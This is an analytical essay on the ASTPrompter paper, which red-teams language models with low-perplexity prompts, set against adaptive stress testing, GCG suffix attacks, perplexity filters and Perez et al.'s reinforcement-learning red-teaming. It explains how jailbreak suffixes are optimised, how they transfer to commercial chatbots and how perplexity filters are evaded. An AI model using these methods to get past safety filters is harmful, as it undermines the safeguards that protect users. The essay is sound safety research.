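# Houjun Liu's case for red-teaming language models with likely prompts

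## The position and the ideas behind it

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it behave badly. Researchers often automate the search by having one model, the adversary, write attacks and a second, frozen model, the defender, respond to them. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ASTPrompter* that failures that probable text can trigger deserve more attention than failures that need a string nobody would write. They say most designers of automated red-teaming aim for a high attack success rate, the share of attacks that get unsafe output from the defender, and so end up with attacks that are very improbable as text.

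Amelia Hardy and Houjun Liu are equal first authors of the paper. Their co-authors are Allie Griffith, Bernard Lange, Duncan Eddy and Mykel Kochenderfer, who heads the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. Kochenderfer has worked for years on safety tests for aircraft and self-driving cars, and the paper's central idea comes from that work.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues accept that a search that ignores how probable prompts are may be useful for finding the worst case in a finished product. They also want to search for probable prompts, for three reasons. Probable attacks are harder to filter out, they are more likely to come up when a user intends no harm, and they make better negative examples, meaning texts that show a model in training what not to produce. They contrast their method with others, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that uses a model's gradients to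 choose an often unreadable string of tokens, and the reinforcement-learning red-teaming that Ethan Perez and colleagues described in 2022.

### Base models and perplexity

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The defenders in *ASTPrompter* are models without this safety training.

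A base model has no trained refusals for an attacker to get around, so the experiments start from a harmless Reddit conversation. The adversary adds a passage, and the defender continues from there. The defender fails if its continuation turns hateful, sexual or otherwise unsafe. Hardy, Liu and colleagues point out that this can happen even when nobody is attacking, because the training data includes harmful text that internet users wrote.

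To say which passages are probable, they use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model, per token. Let *s* be the conversation so far and *a* a new passage of *n* tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given everything before it. Suppose a passage has three tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50. Their product is 1/1000, the geometric mean is 1/10, and the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means that the model assigns the text high probability.

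The paper gives its results as log perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity. Text that an untuned copy of Llama-3.1 8B (a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters) writes by itself has a log perplexity of about 3.07. Since *e* to the power 3.07 is about 21.5, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 21 equally probable tokens at each step. Differences look small on this scale, since a rise of 0.7 roughly doubles the perplexity.

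In the paper, a "likely prompt" is one to which the defender itself assigns low perplexity. Such a prompt is typical, token by token, of what the defender would produce in that place, though the exact wording is still improbable. A passage of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 21.5 has a probability of roughly one in 4 × 10²⁶, and almost any particular passage of that length is improbable. Likelihood also depends on the model, so a prompt that is likely for one defender may be unlikely for another. Likely prompts differ from fluent ones, which read as normal language, because an abrupt change of subject in perfect English can still have high perplexity. Hardy, Liu and colleagues want prompts that are both likely and fluent.

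### Adaptive stress testing

Researchers searched for probable failures in other systems before they did so in language models. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and others applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to aircraft collision avoidance. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) why a tester should care about probability. In many domains, a tester who controls the surroundings can almost always produce a failure. For example, the tester can make an oncoming car swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driving software to avoid a crash. Knowing that such a crash is possible does little to help an engineer, who may benefit much more from learning which crash is most probable.

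Lee and colleagues distinguish this from earlier methods of searching for the failure with the lowest "robustness", roughly the one that breaks the safety requirement by the widest margin. Hardy and Liu later drew a similar distinction in red-teaming, between the worst failure and the most likely one.

In AST, the tester treats the system and its surroundings as a sequence of states. At each step *t* something outside the system's control happens, which Lee and colleagues call a disturbance, *x*. It might be a gust of wind, or the movement of another vehicle. The tester needs a model of how probable each disturbance is in each state, *p*(*x* | *s*), and a definition of the set *E* of failure states. The task is then

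$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

In words: among all the sequences of disturbances that end in failure, find the most probable one.

There are far too many sequences to check one by one, so the testers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, so less likely disturbances bring a larger penalty. At the end, the program receives a bonus if the system has failed, and otherwise a penalty that depends on how far the system was from failing. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward reflects the probability of the whole sequence. If the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the program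 does best by first finding any failure, however unlikely, and then looking for more likely ways to reach one.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The disturbances were a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. They modelled the pedestrian's acceleration as a bell curve centred on zero, so the average pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction. The program lost at least 10,000 points for a run without a collision, but typically only tens of points for unusual behaviour on the way to one.

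Two of Koren and colleagues' scenarios differed only in where the pedestrian started. When the pedestrian started 2 metres short of the middle of the near lane, a collision required them to turn towards the car, and the best sequence the program found had a penalty of 62 points. When they started 4 metres short, they only had to keep walking, and the penalty was 1.7. The second collision exposed a real defect in the driving software, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road and so had very little time to react. Koren and colleagues could therefore suggest a specific repair, making the car look beyond the curb.

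The first collision was the most probable crash that the program could find from that starting point, but the pedestrian was to blame. Koren and colleagues write that such cases give the designer no insight into how to improve the car. They propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible as failures, which requires a formal definition of blame. So searching for probable failures is not enough to find useful ones, because the results also depend heavily on what the tester counts as a failure.

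Even the most likely failure can be rare. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18 of them. In one, an aircraft was turning unusually fast while the other was descending steeply, a combination they judged very rare in practice. The search ranks failures by probability, but how much the top-ranked failures matter is a separate judgement.

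Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, name two benefits of knowing the most likely failure. Its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any single failure, and it gives engineers something to fix. The paper also names two limitations. The method needs accurate models of all the actors in the scenario, and the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, in which case the bound does not hold.

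### From pedestrians to prompts

Hardy, Liu and colleagues treat red-teaming as a case of adaptive stress testing. Here the disturbance is the text that the adversary adds to the conversation.

| Part of the method | Car at a crosswalk | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Driving software | The frozen defender |
| State | Positions and speeds of car and pedestrian | The text so far |
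| Disturbance | Pedestrian's acceleration and sensor errors | The adversary's passage |
| Source of probabilities | A separate model of pedestrians | The defender itself |
| Failure | A collision | Unsafe text |

Most of this carries over easily, but the probabilities come from a different source. In the crosswalk example, the model of the pedestrian was separate from the software under test, whereas in *ASTPrompter* the defender is the system being tested and also supplies the estimate of how probable the attack was.

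There is a good argument for using the defender's own probabilities to measure how likely a prompt is. A base model is a statistical model of text that people write, and it gives an exact probability for any passage, so nobody has to build a separate model of users. A base model also makes no firm distinction between the text it is given and the text it generates. If the defender assigns a passage high probability, it might produce that passage unprompted in the middle of a long text and then continue into the unsafe part. For failures of that sort, the defender's own probabilities are exactly the right measure. Hardy, Liu and colleagues describe prompt perplexity in this way, as an indication of how readily the system under test would produce the attacking text.

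Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer asked for accurate models of all the actors, and with a deployed chatbot the main actor is the user. A model trained on web pages and forum threads may be a poor guide to what people ask an assistant. Inferring that a user would probably write a prompt because the defender would probably generate it requires a further premise, that the two distributions are similar enough. The claim about benign users depends on that premise, but the claim about the defender's own output does not.

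In AST the tester maximises the probability of the whole sequence, whereas Hardy, Liu and colleagues divide the log probability of the adversary's passage by its length, as the definition of perplexity requires. Without the division, the adversary could improve its score just by writing less. But the passage with the lowest perplexity need not be the most probable one, so the ceiling that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe is no longer guaranteed, even with a perfect search. The score still favours ordinary routes to failure over strange ones.

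An adversary that writes something vile and gets a vile continuation is partly to blame, like the pedestrian who walks into the car. The failure is real, but it reveals less about the defender than a bad continuation of an innocent passage would.

### The versions of the paper

Hardy, Liu and colleagues revised the paper several times in sixteen months, and the versions differ enough that anyone quoting a number should check which one it comes from. In the first version, posted in July 2024, they used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the larger GPT-2 XL, and looked for toxic text. They added TinyLlama, a small open model, in October 2024 and revised the paper again in January 2025.

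The May 2025 version was closer to a new paper, with a new title and defenders of 7 to 8 billion parameters, among them Llama-3.1 8B. The current text also has a broader notion of failure, "unsafe content", based on the categories of Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying harmful text. The preprint was last revised in September 2025. The published version, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025), *ASTPrompter*, appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to one of the main conferences on language processing.

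The thesis stayed the same through all of this, but the support for it changed. The GPT-2 text presents likely prompts mainly as important cases for evaluating a model and removing toxicity. The later text adds an argument about safety during pre-training, based on 2025 research. The larger models also matter to the argument because, as Hardy, Liu and colleagues noted in the GPT-2 version, perplexity matches people's sense of fluency more closely as the defender grows. With a GPT-2 defender, some of their low-perplexity attacks had degenerated into unstructured abuse, which is hard to present as something an ordinary user might write.

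## The reasons given, and the contrast with GCG and Perez et al.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues give three reasons for preferring likely prompts, and each could hold without the others. A prompt might get past a filter even though no ordinary user would write it, or come up often in ordinary use but make poor training data. In 2024 they mainly emphasized ordinary use, but in the introduction to the 2025 version they mostly emphasize training.

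### GCG and perplexity filters

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed GCG to attack chatbots that refuse harmful requests. The attacker writes a request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and the algorithm chooses a suffix to put after it. Zou and colleagues found, as others had before them, that a chatbot which opens its reply by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The algorithm therefore looks for the suffix that makes an agreeable opening most probable. If *x* is the request, *z* the suffix and *y* the opening (for example, "Sure, here is how to build a bomb"), it minimises

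$$L(z) = -\log p(y \mid x, z)$$

At each step, the algorithm uses the model's gradients to find single-token replacements that might lower this loss, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best. In their comparisons with earlier attacks, Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps on a 20-token suffix.

The formula contains the probability of the reply but not of the suffix, so a readable suffix has no advantage over an unreadable one that works equally well. Unreadable suffixes are also far more numerous. A vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them read as language.

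This makes GCG's suffixes easy to detect. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that computes a prompt's log perplexity under the defender and rejects the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. Hardy, Liu and colleagues train their adversary to keep the same quantity low. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value for any request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of plainly worded harmful requests. They also tried a windowed version, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk's log perplexity is too high, because averaging over a long ordinary request could otherwise mask a short strange suffix. On five chatbots, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one.

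Jain and colleagues then added low perplexity to GCG's objective, to test whether an attacker who knew about the filter could evade it. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, the attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffix made them barely more effective than the bare request. Ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average, against 32% for 20-token suffixes, but the windowed filter still caught about two thirds of the ten-token ones. GCG could not easily produce attacks that were both effective and probable, which supports Hardy, Liu and colleagues' decision to build a different kind of search.

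Likely prompts pass a perplexity filter almost by definition. How much this matters depends on whether anyone uses such a filter. Jain and colleagues found that their filter also blocked about one in ten ordinary instructions, which they considered too many if the system simply refused them. They suggest using high perplexity to trigger other checks instead. They also point out that nobody reads a chatbot's inputs before it answers, so an attacker usually gains little by making an attack look innocent.

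Other prompts also pass a perplexity filter. The perplexity threshold let through every request in AdvBench, so blunt requests for something dangerous pass too, and the chatbot's refusal stops them. A developer who ran Llama Guard on the conversation would catch the same failures as *ASTPrompter*, because Llama Guard's ratings define failure there. A list of banned words would miss some hostile text, such as the examples about Muslims that Hardy, Liu and colleagues give, which contain no slurs or swearing. "Harder to filter" is therefore true of perplexity filters and word lists, but they do not show it for filters in general.

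### Ordinary use and the method of Perez et al.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues cite GCG and earlier work by Ethan Perez and others as evidence that existing methods find improbable attacks. But in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had much the same aim as *ASTPrompter*. They wanted test cases in "well-formed natural language", so that the failures would resemble those users might encounter, and they contrasted this with the nonsense strings from earlier gradient-based searches.

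The defender in Perez et al. was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, prompted with a hand-written introduction to act as a chatbot. Another copy of Gopher, the adversary, wrote the questions, and a smaller model estimated the probability *r* that each reply was offensive. At first, they did not train the adversary. They gave it the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and collected half a million questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

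This is good evidence for the argument from ordinary use. The classifier rated only 2.3% of the questions as offensive, and about five in six failures followed a question it rated inoffensive. The questions were the kind of small talk Gopher readily writes, and nobody had searched for ones that would cause trouble. But a model wrote them, not users, so the 3.7% is not a rate for real conversations.

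To get failures more often, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary on the questions that had worked and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward for a question was

$$R = -\log(1 - r)$$

This is about 0.7 when the classifier gives an even chance that the reply is offensive, and about 4.6 when it is 99% sure. Text without a question mark received −3. An adversary with only this reward may end up repeating a single successful question, so they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

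$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(x) - \log \pi_0(x)\right]$$

Here π is the adversary during training, π₀ is the adversary before reinforcement learning, and the average is over the questions that π writes. The penalty grows as π writes more text that π₀ would rarely have produced. The penalty has weight α, and the rest of the training objective has weight 1 − α.

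| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adversary | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, the adversary got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". A typical one was "If you were invisible, what would you do?" *No Offense Taken* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with the same methods. The most successful adversary got offensive replies 69% of the time, and its questions were much more alike than those of the untrained one.

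"Gibberish" therefore fairly describes GCG's suffixes but not these questions. The invisibility question is normal English, and someone might well ask it of a chatbot for fun. The weakness of Perez et al.'s method is repetition. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the KL penalty as common practice for keeping prompts close to natural language and avoiding gibberish, though Perez and colleagues introduced it to prevent repetition and relied on starting from a pre-trained model to keep the questions well formed.

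Perez et al.'s method also took likelihood into account. The term −log π₀(*x*) in the penalty measures how improbable a question is under the starting adversary, a fine-tuned copy of the same model as the defender. *ASTPrompter* instead uses the defender's own probabilities, calculated in the context of an existing conversation. The invisibility question is a natural way to start a chat. It would be just as fluent in the middle of a Reddit thread about phone repairs, but the defender would probably assign it a low probability there. Context is *ASTPrompter*'s main addition here, and it makes the difference between fluent and likely prompts matter in practice.

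Hardy, Liu and colleagues describe Perez and colleagues' method in ways that do not fit together well. In their introduction, they give it as an example of a search that produces improbable text, although Perez and colleagues measured the variety of their questions, not their perplexity. In their review of related work, they say it produces fluent prompts but assumes an adversary who is trying to break the model. They are right about the fluency. Their claim about intent fits a later experiment, in which Perez and colleagues told the adversary to provoke Gopher subtly over several turns, but not the half a million questions that came from a neutral heading. Reinforcement learning did reward the adversary for causing offence, as it does in *ASTPrompter*.

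Hardy, Liu and colleagues also write that Perez and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, but Gopher was a base model with an introduction, which makes it more like the defenders in *ASTPrompter* than that description suggests. They cite Perez and colleagues for one of their baselines, supervised fine-tuning, but used different training data. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned on questions that had already made their own defender fail, while Hardy, Liu and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a general collection of text openings for testing toxicity. Perez and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the most effective of the earlier methods, is not among the named baselines, though one setting of *ASTPrompter* comes close to it.

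### Attackers who choose their prompts

The argument from ordinary use assumes that prompts arrive roughly in proportion to their probability. Attackers choose prompts deliberately, so a prompt's rarity in normal use gives no protection against someone who wants to use it. This problem hardly arises in the settings adaptive stress testing comes from, since gusts of wind aren't aimed at an aircraft's weak points and few pedestrians try to get hit, but some chatbot users do try to cause a failure.

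Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations. An ordinary prompt appears in one of every 100,000, or 10,000 in total, and the chatbot fails on it 2% of the time, which makes 200 failures. A strange string makes the chatbot fail 90% of the time but never arises by chance, so at first it causes no failures, and a tester who ranks prompts by probability would put it last. Then someone posts the string online and 1,000 people each use it once, causing 900 failures. It would have taken only 223 uses to exceed the ordinary prompt's 200 failures.

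This kind of copying is realistic. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to the same model. Suffixes they found using open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals they couldn't access. When they tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests, at least one succeeded for 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of those to GPT-4, but only 2.1% of those to Claude 2. Those chatbots date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that many people can use the result of one person's compute-intensive search.

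Perez and colleagues had already raised the problem that testers have to defend against every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. They gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

Which kind of testing matters more depends on the harm the failures do as well as their number. Abuse in reply to a small-talk question reaches someone who did not ask for it, unlike an insult that a user pasted in a string to get. For hateful or sexual text, which makes up much of what *ASTPrompter* looks for, 200 unsought failures might therefore be worse than 900 deliberate ones. For instructions on building a weapon, the deliberate failures would be worse, since the harm comes mainly from people who want the instructions.

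In 2025, Hardy, Liu and colleagues answered the objection briefly by conceding that methods that ignore perplexity may suit worst-case testing in post-training. They claim that likely prompts are needed for models that have only been pre-trained, as negative examples and as a test of perplexity filters.

For base models this is a reasonable reply, since they have no refusals for GCG to get past. Jain and colleagues add that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning, and so doesn't need an attack. For a chatbot with real users, the concession is much larger. The argument from ordinary use applies most naturally to chatbots, but so does the objection. The right balance between the two kinds of testing depends on how many users are attackers and what they want, neither of which can be inferred from the defender's perplexity.

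### Negative examples

With the move to pre-training, the argument depends much more on the claim that likely prompts make better negative examples. Hardy, Liu and colleagues support this claim with two citations. They cite *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) as finding that models learn more effectively from low-perplexity data, and infer that the most useful negative examples will also have low perplexity.

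Thrush and colleagues found something different. They took 90 existing language models and measured each one's loss, which is closely related to log perplexity, on text from 9,841 web domains. For each domain *j* they then computed

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \neq l} \mathrm{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\bigl(\mathrm{rank}_j(x_{k,j}) - \mathrm{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\bigr)$$

where *y* is a model's error on a benchmark and *x* is its loss on the domain. The sum runs over pairs of models, and it is large when the models that make more errors also tend to have higher loss on that domain. Thrush and colleagues selected the domains with the highest scores as training data. Small models that they trained on this selection did better than models trained on a random sample.

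So Thrush and colleagues chose text on which better models have lower perplexity, which is not the same as choosing text with low perplexity. Suppose all 90 models have a perplexity of about 5 on one website, with small differences unrelated to their quality, while on another the weakest models have a perplexity of 60 and the best have 30. Their method would choose the second site, although every model has a higher perplexity on it. Their experiments also measured general ability and used the selected text as examples to imitate. Even if low-perplexity text were better for that purpose, it might not be better for teaching a model what to avoid.

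The other citation, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), argues more broadly that safety training after pre-training is brittle, because a model that has learned harmful patterns cannot easily unlearn them. Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness, rewrote harmful passages with explanations and context, turned some of them into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and tagged harmful text so that the model could learn to steer away from it. These measures cut the attack success rate of their 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, which is good evidence that safety work during pre-training can help. But they selected passages by harmfulness and did not compare likely negative examples with unlikely ones.

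Hardy, Liu and colleagues make a better argument in their conclusion, which doesn't depend on either citation. They argue that passages the defender might write on its own are especially important to include in safety training. Training a model to avoid a passage it often writes changes what it would otherwise write, while training it to avoid a GCG suffix changes almost nothing, because it would almost never write one.

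That argument applies to what a model writes, not to how it responds to what others write. A developer who wants a chatbot to resist GCG suffixes might well train it on them, even though they are improbable. Jain and colleagues tried this kind of training and concluded that doing it well was still an open problem.

A direct test of the claim would train copies of the same model on two equally harmful sets of negative examples, one with low perplexity and one with high, and compare how often the copies fail. Hardy, Liu and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 on negative examples from their adversary, and it became safer, but they did not train another on high-perplexity examples for comparison.

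## What the experiments found

### The reward and the training loop

Hardy, Liu and colleagues train their adversary to prefer the better of two attacks it has written. Each training conversation starts from a harmless Reddit post. The adversary writes two alternative passages to follow it, the defender continues from each, and an automatic judge scores how unsafe the results are. In the 2024 GPT-2 experiments, a conversation ran for three such turns.

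The reward for a passage has three parts. If *s* is the conversation so far, *a* the adversary's passage of *n* tokens and *d* the defender's reply, then

$$R = U(d) + U(a, d) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

*U* is the judge's score, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The judge scores the reply alone, then the passage and reply together. The last term is the passage's mean log-probability under the defender (its negative log perplexity), weighted by γ. In 2024, the combined score had half the weight of the reply's score, and γ was 0.1.

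Suppose the opening is a post about a broken phone. Passage A is an irritable complaint about the repair shop, and passage B is a sudden string of insults. With invented scores, the ranking might go like this:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafety of the reply | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Unsafety of passage and reply together | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mean log-probability of the passage | −3 | −6 |
| Reward with γ = 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
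| Reward with γ = 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

If likelihood has no weight, training pushes the adversary toward the insults. With γ = 0.25, it pushes the adversary toward the complaint, even though the complaint elicits a milder failure. The preference switches at γ = 1/6.

In adaptive stress testing, a large enough bonus for failure ensures that any failure scores higher than any non-failure, but this reward gives no such guarantee. The two unsafety scores total at most 2, so with γ = 0.25 a harmless passage can outscore the worst possible failure if its log perplexity is more than 8 lower. Hardy, Liu and colleagues reply that the adversary's passages are samples from a language model, which rarely become that improbable unless training has broken the model. Their GPT-2 results support this. With the 2024 weights, the gap would have to exceed 15, but the least probable attack on GPT-2 had a log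 perplexity of 9.9.

Once the judge has ranked the two passages, the adversary learns from them by identity preference optimisation (IPO). Call the winner *a*⁺ and the loser *a*⁻, and let π be the adversary in training and π₀ the model it started from. The method computes

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid s)}$$

and minimises

$$L = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

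Here *h* measures how far training has shifted the adversary towards the winner and away from the loser. The loss is smallest when *h* reaches 1/(2β), which is 50 for the value they used, β = 0.01. Because this target is finite, the method limits how far the adversary drifts from ordinary language, much as the KL penalty did for Perez and colleagues. Only the order of the two rewards matters, so the adversary would learn the same thing if passage A's reward exceeded passage B's by 0.01 instead of the 0.25 in the example.

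An untrained adversary seldom makes the defender fail, so it has few successes to learn from. In 2024, Hardy, Liu and colleagues therefore mixed material from RealToxicityPrompts into training, a method they call weak supervision.

### Removing parts of the reward

The 2024 paper includes an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. GPT-2 was both adversary and defender, and the Detoxify classifier scored text for toxicity from 0 to 1.

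| Source of the attacks | Log perplexity | Toxicity of the reply | Toxicity of attack and reply together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 3.082 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| *ASTPrompter* | 3.095 | 0.331 | 0.853 |
| Without the reply score | 2.887 | 0.297 | 0.829 |
| Without the combined score | 2.747 | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Without the likelihood term | 3.971 | 0.736 | 0.932 |
| Without the likelihood term or supervision | 3.996 | 0.819 | 0.952 |
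| GPT-2 fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts | 4.049 | 0.117 | 0.253 |
| Human-written prompts (BAD) | 4.447 | 0.054 | 0.145 |

The full method made GPT-2's replies more than nine times as toxic on average, using attacks almost exactly as probable as the text an untrained GPT-2 writes. About a third of the replies scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with less than 3% for the untrained adversary. This is the best evidence in either version that text a model might well produce itself can trigger many failures. Each row comes from a single random seed, so small differences between rows could be chance, but this difference is far too large to be.

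The version trained without the likelihood term or supervision is the only stand-in for the reinforcement learning of Perez and colleagues. Compared with the full method, it made the replies about two and a half times as toxic, and its attacks had about two and a half times the perplexity. In one example without the likelihood term, the adversary's text turned almost at once into a list of sexual terms and swear words. Searching for success alone therefore did drift towards less probable text, as Hardy, Liu and colleagues say it does. The match with Perez and colleagues' method is loose, though, because this adversary learned from ranked pairs, attacked a far smaller model and, unlike theirs, was still rewarded for being toxic itself.

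That last reward, the combined score, matters most. When Hardy, Liu and colleagues removed the score for the defender's reply, the replies were almost as toxic, but when they removed the combined score, the adversary did little better than an untrained one. They explain that failures are too rare at the start for an adversary to learn from them alone. The combined score also rewards the adversary for writing something toxic itself, which is much easier, and toxic replies tend to follow.

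Many of the attacks were themselves toxic. Attack and reply together scored above 0.5 for toxicity in 85.9% of cases, but the reply alone did so in only 33.3%. So in at least half of all cases, the exchange was toxic but the defender's reply was not. Perez and colleagues' untrained adversary did much better here, since most of its successes followed inoffensive questions. Hardy, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future work penalise the adversary's own toxicity.

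The paper identifies political topics, sexual content and profanity as the adversary's usual strategies. Some of the attacks are fairly innocent. In one political example, the adversary continues the word "Recently" with a sentence that many people might write, about the FBI releasing documents on Russian hacking.

### Perplexity and what people type

The last row of the table counts against the argument from ordinary use. BAD, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, contains messages that people wrote to get chatbots to say offensive things. These messages have a plain perplexity of about 85, compared with 22 for *ASTPrompter*'s attacks and 54 for the attacks without the likelihood term or supervision. So even the output of an adversary with no reason to write probable text was more likely under GPT-2 than messages that people had actually typed. If perplexity under the defender were a good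 measure of what users type, the human messages should not have had the highest perplexity.

This result has two limitations. The people who wrote the BAD messages were trying to provoke a chatbot, so they are a poor sample of users in general, and they were not replying to Reddit posts.

The other reason is the way the models' text was sampled. At each step, a temperature setting of 0.7 made the more probable tokens even more likely, and the model then chose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. People have no such restriction and often use words to which a model assigns low probability, so text sampled this way will tend to have lower perplexity than human text, regardless of topic. The rows of model-written text are still comparable with one another, because the same settings apply to all of them. But if sampling accounts for much of the gap,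 low perplexity is partly a sign that a machine wrote the text, which does not help a tester looking for realistic prompts.

In their discussion of limitations, Hardy, Liu and colleagues write that fluency and likelihood "are not the same concept", and give the higher perplexity of human-written prompts as an example. They use the distinction to suggest searching for prompts that are both fluent and likely on instruction-tuned models. They do not ask whether it weakens the claim that likely prompts are the ones a benign user would write.

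Text can also be too probable to be realistic. When GPT-2 XL served as both adversary and defender, the attacks had a mean log perplexity of 1.235 (a perplexity of about 3.4), compared with 3.455 (about 32) for an untrained adversary. A sample exchange that begins "Mondays, am I right?" keeps repeating the same phrases about how the world has changed and what "you" think about high school and college. Hardy, Liu and colleagues describe these exchanges as substantially more fluent than those of the smaller model. They are certainly more grammatical, but few people write like that. The reward always favours lower perplexity, so it does not stop the adversary from becoming more predictable than any human writer.

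The Reddit data could have allowed a fairer comparison. The posts come from real threads, so the perplexity of the human replies would show what is normal in that context. The 2024 tables do not include this figure. With it, a tester could aim for the perplexity of real comments instead of the lowest possible perplexity.

None of this damages the claim about the defender's own output. The experiments support that claim well, and say very little about users.

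### Llama-3.1 8B

The main comparison in the 2025 experiments uses Llama-3.1 8B as the defender and includes two important baselines. One is a model fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts. The other is AdvPrompter, an earlier method that trains a model to write readable suffixes that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests.

| Adversary | Unsafe outputs | Log perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
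| *ASTPrompter* | 39.0% | 3.667 | 39 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 7.4% | 3.527 | 34 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 4.415 | 83 |

In their abstract, Hardy, Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate 5.1 times higher, with inputs 2.1 times more likely. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons. *ASTPrompter*'s success rate was about five times that of the fine-tuned baseline (5.3 times when calculated from the rounded percentages), but its prompts were slightly less likely than that baseline's, with a perplexity about 15% higher. The figure of 2.1 is the ratio of AdvPrompter's perplexity to *ASTPrompter*'s.

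*ASTPrompter* had 6.8 times AdvPrompter's success rate at less than half the perplexity, a more impressive result than the abstract suggests. It was also much more successful than the fine-tuned baseline, though its prompts were slightly less likely. Both are good results, but no single baseline in this comparison was both five times less successful and limited to prompts half as likely.

The phrase "2.1 times more likely" can also be misleading, because perplexity is an average per token. A ratio of 2.1 per token makes a 20-token passage about three million times more probable. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase how much more often anyone would encounter such a prompt.

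The attacks on GPT-2 were about as probable as its own text. The attacks on Llama were less probable than ordinary Llama output, with about 1.8 times the perplexity of text that an untuned copy of the model writes, but they were still much closer to ordinary output than AdvPrompter's attacks were.

Neither baseline is strong. The fine-tuned model was never trained against the defender. AdvPrompter did favour low-perplexity prompts, as measured by a separate base model, but its designers built it to get past refusals, and a base model continuing a Reddit thread doesn't refuse. Much of *ASTPrompter*'s lead may come simply from training against the right target. The comparison shows that the method works, but not that it outperforms a good search method aimed at the same kind of failure.

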